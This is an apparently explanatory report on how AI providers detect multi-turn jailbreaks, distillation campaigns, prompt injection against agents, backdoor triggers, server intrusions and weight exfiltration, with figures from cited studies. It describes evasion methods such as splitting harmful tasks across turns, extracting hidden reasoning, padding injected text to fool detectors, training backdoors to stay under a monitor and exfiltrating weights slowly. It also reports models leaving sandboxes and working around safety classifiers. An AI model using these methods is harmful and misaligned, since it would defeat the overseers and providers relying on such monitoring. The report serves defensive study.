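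Lorden's theorem shows that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay before an alarm for a given limit on false alarms, at least when that limit is strict. The theorem assumes that the evidence averages below zero in honest conversations and above zero once an attack begins. The carefully split attack in the table does not meet this condition.

### A test in which the evidence did not add up

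Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such a monitor in *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit published in August. They ran 6,000 conversations with six open-weight models, using attacks that divided a harmful task over four turns. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor flagged 306 (12.1%) of these. It also flagged 523 (15.1%) of the 3,474 conversations that the researchers counted as clean.

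The monitor did slightly worse than chance. It raised an alarm in 13.8% of all conversations, and random alarms at that rate would have caught about 349 of the successful attacks. How often it raised an alarm for a model also had little to do with how often attacks on that model succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1 and 21% of those with Gemma 4, yet the monitor flagged 12.7% of the DeepSeek-R1 conversations and 26.8% of the Gemma 4 ones.

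Pratap and colleagues blame the assumption behind the theorem. Each turn was polite and looked harmless, so its score fell in the normal range and the running total kept returning to zero. The harmful purpose appeared only when someone considered the turns together, so adding up their separate scores could not reveal it.

These results probably make the general method look worse than it is. Half of the tests used a simple keyword search to score the turns and half used a language model, and the published figures combine the two. The framework behind the monitor had earlier succeeded 93% of the time on another set of split tasks, whose individual steps were more suspicious. The 15.1% is also a poor guide to how often the monitor would flag honest users, because "clean" here means that no jailbreak succeeded, and many of these conversations were probably failed attacks. But the attack prompts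 came mostly from public sources and nobody had adapted them to this monitor, so a determined attacker might do even better.

The researchers recommend detectors that assess the purpose of a whole conversation. Anthropic's exchange classifier already scores each answer in the context of the whole conversation. But an attacker can also divide the work among several conversations or accounts, so that no single conversation contains the whole plan.

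### The scale of distillation campaigns

Distillation is the best-documented attack of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also described campaigns by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and others.

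Divided among the accounts, these huge totals become much less conspicuous. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives one set of figures, from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. The others in this table come from Anthropic's September report:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
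|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |

The last column is a rough average, calculated as if every account was active throughout. Many were probably banned or replaced along the way, which would make the real daily rates higher. The Zhipu figure is also calculated as if the accounts and exchanges belong to the same ten days.

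Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent about one request every 100 seconds. That is a lot for a person typing into a chat window, but not for a company that processes documents through the API or a programmer running several agents, since an agent sends a new request after nearly every step. The Moonshot accounts sent fewer requests on average than many people send in a morning.

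Limiting each account's use would therefore achieve little. If Anthropic allowed only 100 exchanges per account per day, it would obstruct many paying customers, while an attacker with 30,000 accounts could still collect 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Stricter checks on new customers would make accounts harder to obtain, but Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, points out that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

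The two Alibaba totals also suggest that the campaign continued after Anthropic recognised it. If Anthropic counted both in the same way, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, when the company already knew enough to write to the senators. That would be over 2 million a day. Anthropic may instead have later identified traffic it had missed.

### Other accounts of the campaigns, and the replies

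Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, but other organisations describe similar activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. In a February memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggests that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation have not eliminated it.

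In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematic distillation (summarised in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

The accused companies have said little in press reports. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the time of publication. They also quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic later accused too. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress.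 The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the American accusations and said that China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is common. The dispute is about permission and false accounts.

### Linking accounts to one another

To recognise a campaign, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. They also sent identical patterns of requests with coordinated timing, which suggested that a program was dividing one stream of work among them. Anthropic also compares network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request.

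Prompt text can also link accounts. Alibaba's fixed prompt, for example, put the same sentence in requests from accounts with different names and cards. A provider could search for looser similarities much as Chen and colleagues did with pictures, by turning each prompt into a code and looking for similar codes across accounts. Attackers can respond by having a language model reword every prompt, which corresponds to rotating the pictures.

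Changes in behaviour can connect accounts too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Thousands of independent customers rarely switch the same kind of work to a new model on the same day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. If a stream of requests stops in one group of accounts and resumes in another, the provider has a reason to compare the two groups.

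A single match between two accounts is weak evidence that they belong to the same operation, because office workers may share a network address and strangers may copy the same prompt from a tutorial. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, which makes about 5 billion possible pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching on any given signal, about 5 million pairs will match on that signal by accident. Only about 5,000 pairs will match on two independent signals, and about five will match on three. Real signals are seldom independent, because colleagues in one office may share an address, a payment card and working hours, but this invented example shows why investigators want several different kinds of link before treating a group of accounts as one operation.

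Attackers try to remove the links between their requests or accounts. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. An attacker can also use one account from many network addresses, a method mentioned in the US advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This hides the attacker's location but creates a new signal, since few honest customers connect from so many places.

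Links between accounts can also mislead. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, because the companies used the same proxy services. Accounts that share infrastructure may therefore have the same supplier but be used by different organisations. Proxy services also mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which helps hide it. Those customers pay for their own requests, whereas the attackers in Juuti and colleagues' study would have had to pay for their dummy queries.

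### How classifiers for extraction differ from those for harmful content

A classifier for weapons or hacking looks for dangerous information, but most distillation requests contain none because they concern ordinary programming, data analysis or reasoning. A classifier for extraction has to estimate whether someone is collecting the answers to train a model. According to Anthropic, the typical signs are a very large volume of requests in a few areas, a highly repetitive structure, and subjects that closely match what is valuable in training. These signs appear across many requests, so the evidence becomes clear only after some of the answers have been sent.

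An important exception is an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, which a classifier can look for in a single request. Attackers especially want this text because it teaches another model how to solve problems. Providers usually show users only a summary, so an attacker has to ask for the full text somehow. In the campaign against Gemini, one instruction required the language of the model's "thinking content" to match the user's language. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It does not say how many of the 100,000 prompts had arrived by then.

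Other attempts are less direct. One attacker asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek used another method. Claude's API can return a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, so that a later request can continue from that reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. A detector might look for a reference that appears in a session other than the one that produced it.

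Attackers also test which methods work. One laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A long run of failed extraction attempts from linked accounts could warn a provider before the main campaign begins.

Classifiers for harmful content sometimes also hinder distillation. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards on those abilities than earlier models. Anthropic says the safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Such classifiers protect only the abilities that the provider already restricts.

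The hardest requests to recognise are those that real people wrote for another purpose. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. The prompts had no common template and covered whatever those customers needed, so they lacked the repetition a provider would otherwise look for. Real photographs defeated the early detector for copied image classifiers in a similar way. When the prompts are genuine, a provider has to rely on links between the accounts, or on the later step in which the attacker tries to recover the reasoning.

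## How is a takeover of an AI agent or of the servers behind a model recognised?

An attacker who misuses or copies a model through its interface has to send it requests, but one who hijacks another person's agent can instead place the attack in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. The account, the payment card and the user's request are then all genuine. An intruder on the servers behind a model may never use the interface at all. Defenders therefore have to monitor what the agent reads, what happens inside the model, and what the agent and the servers do next.

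### Why planted instructions are hard to tell from data

Labels can mark where the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside material begin, and developers train models to give outside material less authority. But the same layers process all three, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data.

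An instruction is an attack if the wrong person wrote it and the user would not want it followed, but the wording may not show either of these things. "Forward this invoice to the accounts team" could be an ordinary line in an email between colleagues or an order meant for the agent that reads it. Some outside instructions are also useful. A programmer may want an agent to follow the setup guide in a code repository, so a detector that removed every instruction would break the task.

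### How often attacks on agents succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

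About 3.2% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But a real attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

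An attack's success also depends on what the agent does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. A single attempt against an agent that used a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

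Newer models are harder to hijack. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes an analysis which found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this under a reassuring headline.

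An earlier browser test measured the model's own resistance separately from the effect of safeguards. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The company considers even 1% a meaningful risk.

### Screening what the agent reads

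The easiest safeguard to add is a small classifier that checks each tool output, such as an email or a search result, before the agent reads it. It needs no change to the agent or the model. If the classifier flags something, the system removes that text or stops and asks a person.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors on two simulated agent settings. AgentDojo contains office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench contains customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without an attack, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted instructions, reran the same calls and labelled every output that changed as an attack. A third test, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

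The table shows six of the detectors. The second column uses each detector's normal threshold. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
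| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company choosing a detector by its BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo at this false-positive rate. Liu traces this to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 BIPIA texts. The data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on the attack's wording did not help. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks used in the tests, but it did contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Detection depended on whether the training texts resembled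 the texts an agent reads.

False alarms do more harm with an agent than in a chat, because a single one can end a whole task. PIGuard gave its highest score to a banking tool's message "Password updated." It flagged under a third of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, but those false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, even though each task had only three or four outputs. If false alarms were independent, even a 1% false-alarm rate per output would interrupt about 63% of tasks with a hundred outputs.

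Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool output and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something else. The models caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the two agent tests, fewer than the best small detectors, and used far more compute. Nearly every method missed most instructions to perform an unrelated but harmless task. All the attacks came from public collections, so an attacker who targeted a particular detector would probably evade it more often.

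Swanda and colleagues collect research papers and security reports every night to decide which new attacks need a text-matching rule. A formula ranks the attacks, weighting the technique and the credibility of the source twice as heavily as the affected model and the ease of the attack. Analysts test each new rule on earlier prompts to check that it doesn't block legitimate work.

### Reading the model's internal state

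A text filter can detect an instruction, but not whether the model is about to follow it. The values the model computes internally might show whether it will. Gupta and Tembey compared five ways of reading these values on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They tested each model with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 similar harmless prompts, and recorded which attacks it followed.

Two of the methods show the contrast best:

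- PIShield is a probe that reads one layer's activations at the end of the prompt. Its training separates prompts that contain an injection from those that don't.
- Attention Tracker uses attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Its score rises when the model pays less attention to the user's original instruction.

Gupta and Tembey measured each method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

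| Method and model | Attacks the model obeyed | Attacks the model ignored |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield was better at recognising attacks that failed, which is useful for learning that someone is attacking but less useful for stopping a takeover. Attention Tracker was better at recognising attacks that worked, probably because a model has to draw on the planted text to obey it. Each of the other three methods also leaned the same way on both models, so the pattern does not seem to be specific to one model.

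A model can recognise an attack without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in which a probe correctly flagged an injection in 634 steps of agents' work. In 47% of those steps, the model stated the risk but still took an action that did nothing to prevent it.

The prompts in these tests clearly separated the task from the outside material, which real agents' prompts may not do. An AUROC also summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a working detector would raise.

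### Watching what the agent does

A hijacked agent has to use its tools to do damage, and using them leaves records. One simple sign is an action that doesn't fit the task, as when the Superhuman assistant was supposed to summarise mail but submitted a form on an unknown website. Defenders can also look for the use of a tool that the task doesn't require, a new destination for data, or a request for wider permissions.

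Such rules fail when the harmful action fits the task. The email agent in the competition was allowed to mark messages as read, and marking a message as read sends nothing to a stranger. To recognise this attack, a monitor has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the records of finished sessions. They trained several on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions, and tested them on recorded AgentDojo sessions. None did better than chance (AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52). The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the detectors trained on AgentDrift had learned features of that collection instead of general signs of hijacking.

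Some of those features are easy for an attacker to change. In AgentDrift, the length of the text that tools returned was a strong clue. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's catch rate from 77.1% to 3.3%, and another's from 68.2% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer texts would still have hijacked the agent.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, worked much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of about 0.93 for either of two underlying models. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. It leaves out what the tools returned, so the model is not exposed to the instructions planted there.

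Even so, the monitor's alarms would often be false. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 20 of a company's 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would catch 18 and raise about 170 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, so about one alarm in three would be real at the same rate of hijacking.

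Even without an attacker, an agent can do something its user never authorised. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by leaving a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In ordinary internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. An investigator who finds a suspicious action therefore has to check what the agent had read to learn whether somebody else instructed it.

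The three kinds of check also work at different times. A text filter can run before the agent reads anything, and most of the internal methods can run before it answers. Records of actions provide the most direct evidence of harm, but reviewing them after a session ends cannot prevent it. A company could instead run a monitor like AlignmentCheck before each action, which would require an extra language model call at every step.

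### Recognising a hidden trigger while the model runs

A backdoor can be harder to detect than a planted instruction, which has to appear in something the agent reads. A backdoor may react to a harmless word or a particular style of writing, which a text filter is unlikely to flag. A company that downloads a modified model may not know that it contains a backdoor, let alone what triggers it.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, April 2026) presents a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. The method compares how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer with the changes clean prompts cause. The researchers expected clean prompts to produce small, regular changes and a trigger to produce sudden jumps, because the trigger has to switch the model to a different behaviour.

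The method looks at the last token of the prompt. If hₗ is the list of activations at layer *l*, the change to the next layer is:

dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

For each number in this list, the system subtracts the average for clean prompts, μₗ, and divides by the usual variation, σₗ. The layer's score is the overall size of the result:

sₗ = ‖(dₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

Dividing each shift by the number's normal variation makes small but unusual shifts visible. Suppose one number normally varies by 0.1 and another by 2. If both shift by 0.5, the first counts as 5 and the second as 0.25.

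Next, the system puts the layer scores on a common scale, giving a list z with one number per layer. It combines them into a single distance from the clean average, z̄:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄))

The matrix P describes how the layers' scores vary together in clean prompts. If two layers' scores usually rise together, the system does not count a joint rise twice, but even a small deviation from that pattern can increase the distance a lot. The system estimates all of these values from 200 clean examples. It sets the threshold so that about 10% of them would exceed it, scoring each example with P estimated from the other 199. If a new prompt's distance exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message before the model produces any tokens.

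Min and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, hidden trigger and harmful behaviour:

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The miss rates for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B each leave out one combination in which the model misbehaved even on clean prompts, so the method had no normal behaviour to compare against. Including those combinations raises the rates to 9.4% for Llama-3 and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

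The check hardly slows the model because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Throughput stayed within 0.1% of normal on the two models that the researchers timed. False alarms are a much bigger problem. The system would refuse about one harmless prompt in seven, compared with one query in 2,000 for Anthropic's weapons classifiers. At that rate it might serve as the first stage of a cascade, but it could not refuse prompts by itself in a popular product.

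The same method also flagged 92% to 100% of one well-known type of role-play jailbreak, and every planted text instruction in tests with emails and programming questions. When the planted material was code among other code, the detection rate ranged from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on the larger Qwen model. The 200 examples have to resemble the company's real traffic, because general examples did not work for emails or programming.

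An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to keep the distance low. Min and colleagues tried this with three backdoors on Llama-3. When the training pushed hardest to keep the distance low, 76.5% of prompts with one type of trigger went undetected, but only 16.5% and 4% of those with the other two. Hiding a change from every layer at once is harder than hiding it from one, and a simpler version of the method that monitored a single layer missed far more, between 35% and 98.5%.

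### Connecting events on the servers

All of these checks depend on the defender still controlling the machines. An intruder on the servers could switch the checks off or copy the model's files, and may leave no trace in any prompt. The main evidence of such an intrusion is the telemetry other online businesses use, such as records of logins, programs started, files opened, credentials used and network connections.

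A single record rarely proves a takeover. Suppose a program that processes uploaded files starts a command shell at 2:10 a.m. Two minutes later, the same machine requests a cloud credential, and at 2:20 someone uses that credential to list the files in another cluster. An engineer might have a good reason to do any of these things. Security software connects the three events because they share a machine or a credential and occurred within minutes of each other. It can also compare them with what that machine normally does and raise one alarm for the whole sequence.

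Anthropic describes recent intrusions by criminals it believes are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. They test stolen keys in batches, then use one that works to collect more credentials inside the victim's systems. They also create their own keys and login sessions to keep their access after the victim replaces the stolen key. Each of these steps can leave a record. A defender who cancels the stolen key should therefore also look for keys that nobody in the company asked for.

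### Data pipelines, sandboxes and gateways

AI platforms contain some machines that other businesses rarely have, and these need their own idea of normal behaviour.

Data pipelines have to open files from strangers, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began with one such dataset. A program that converts datasets should only read a file, write a result and stop. If it requests cloud credentials, that should raise an alarm, even if the same request would be routine from another program.

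Evaluation sandboxes run models or agents on test tasks. They isolate untrusted code, but they often hold API keys because the tests have to call models. The same sandbox can therefore contain hostile text, a program that follows instructions and valuable credentials.

A model gateway forwards requests from a company's applications to several model providers and holds the keys for all of those providers. Anthropic saw several attackers use prompt injection against services that ran LiteLLM, a popular gateway, to extract their production keys, the ones used for real customers. The text of the injection might reveal such a theft. Telemetry might also reveal it by showing that a process read stored keys outside its normal work or that a key was suddenly used from an unfamiliar address.

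Defenders can make these alarms more reliable by planting a decoy key that no legitimate program needs. Any attempt to use it is strong evidence that someone has been searching for credentials.

### One attack repeated against thirty AI companies

The Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing environment, tracked by Anthropic as GTG-50020, exploited such a sandbox. Before turning to AI companies, the attacker had broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, stealing about 26 gigabytes from one victim and seeking $1.5 million to $2.5 million for the data.

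The attacker obtained all the credentials held in the AI vendor's sandbox, including production keys for several model providers. The attacker's system then switched automatically from its own keys to the stolen ones. Next, the attacker used the same infrastructure to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with largely the same method and small changes for each target. The attacker wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Anthropic says that the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems.

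Different defenders could have seen different parts of this. The vendor's records might show a test job reading keys it didn't need and sending them outside. A model provider could have noticed that a customer's key, previously used for product tests, was now being used for requests about breaking into websites. Each of the thirty companies might have seen a burst of automated probing of its web applications, but only someone with evidence from several of them could have seen that it was one campaign. Anthropic has published network addresses that the attacker used, so other companies can search their records for them.

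### Watching outbound traffic for stolen weights

The most valuable files on an AI company's servers are usually the model's weights, also called its parameters. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The large size of a model's weight files makes their theft easier to detect. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A text answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes, so the weights are as large as about 500 million such answers. A server that sends out only text in normal use would not send that much data to a single destination. Copying the weights at one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, and a monitor that counts outgoing data could raise an alarm long before the copy finished.

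An attacker can avoid a sudden peak by copying the file slowly. Spread over 30 days, the same copy needs only about 6 megabits per second, equal to nearly 200 answers a second, which might go unnoticed in a busy service's traffic. The monitor therefore has to add up the data sent to each destination over weeks as well as watch for peaks. Compressing the file or dividing it among many destinations would make the theft even harder to detect.

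The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. According to Anthropic, they move stolen material through channels that include consumer cloud storage, the messaging service Telegram and bulk downloads. They also store it inside the victim's cloud, where a monitor that checks only outgoing traffic would miss the first copy.

Records of who opens the weight files can give an earlier warning. Only a few programs need to read a complete set of weights, mainly those that load the model onto a server, make backups or continue its training. Engineers also have good reasons to move weights between data centres, so a large transfer alone may be a false alarm. It is much more suspicious when an account that has never handled the files reads all of them and data soon starts flowing steadily to a new address.

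## How often do detectors miss attacks or raise false alarms?

Most of the tests described so far included many attacks, because researchers need a large sample to measure a detector. Attacks are usually rare in ordinary use, so a detector with excellent test results can raise alarms that are nearly all false. It may also do worse on real users' prompts, on kinds of attack its designers did not collect, and against attackers who have studied it.

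### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which is about how often Anthropic's probe-based system refused real traffic. The other numbers are only illustrative. On an average day:

- The detector flags 90 attacks and misses 10.
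- It also flags 0.05% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 5,000.
- Of the 5,090 alarms, 90 are real, so the precision is about 1.8%.

The general formula is:

precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

Here a is the share of exchanges that are attacks, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. In the example a is only 0.00001, so false alarms dominate the result. Even a perfect true-positive rate would raise the precision only to about 2%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more:

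| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only one in about 111,000 harmless exchanges, roughly 55 times fewer than in the example.

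People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this idea to computer break-ins, using the example of a small site with a million log entries and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten entries. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real. For two thirds of them to be real, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

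Axelsson expected the people in charge to ignore such a detector eventually. No one had tested this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

Whether a precision of 1.8% is acceptable depends on what the provider does after an alarm. If the system withholds one answer or passes the question to a weaker model, false alarms inconvenience users in one of every 2,000 harmless exchanges. If the provider closed an account after every alarm, about 98 of every 100 closures would be mistakes.

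A provider could also report that 99.9999% of the exchanges that raise no alarm in the example are harmless. That sounds much better, but the figure would be about 99.999% even if the detector caught no attacks, because that share of all exchanges is harmless.

### What a second check adds

A second detector can examine the 5,090 flagged exchanges. If it catches 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 81 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8% to about 62%. However, the two detectors together catch 81% of attacks, compared with 90% for the first alone. The provider can catch some of the missed attacks by lowering the first detector's threshold, as Anthropic did in its cascade.

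The 1% figure is optimistic, though, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second detector are the ones that most resemble attacks, such as a toxicology student's questions, and the same features may cause both detectors to flag them. If the second detector wrongly flagged 10% of these harmless exchanges, 500 false alarms would remain and the precision would be about 14%. A second detector therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, as Anthropic found when it combined a probe with a separate classifier.

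Counting alarms per account can help too. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 accounts that send 20 each, and that 20 of these accounts send five attacks each. The provider investigates only accounts with at least two alarms in a day. If false alarms were independent, about 24 innocent accounts would be investigated, along with practically all 20 attackers. Nearly half of the investigated accounts would then belong to attackers, with no change to the detector.

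In practice, false alarms cluster, because one virologist may trigger several in an afternoon. An attacker who knows the detection rule can also spread attacks over more accounts. Some attacks, such as large distillation campaigns, are not rare.

### Thresholds that fail on real users

All these calculations assume the provider knows its false-positive rate. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector flags only a chosen share of a sample of harmless prompts. This works for prompts like those in the sample, but real users may write quite differently.

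In November, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It tested four detectors, all of which read a model's internals, on four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The attacks were jailbreaks from twelve families, grouped by how they were made. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious.

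The researchers set MTK's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, depending on the model. With a sample of 200, chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. The threshold was too low because the Dolly prompts had lower scores than the real users' prompts.

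The other detectors had similar trouble. On WildChat, thresholds set on Dolly gave false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. This count includes a simple text-based detector used for comparison.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK had relied heavily on a low threshold, and its average detection rate across the families on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57%. With false alarms limited to 1%, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. Even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day in the example with 10 million exchanges.

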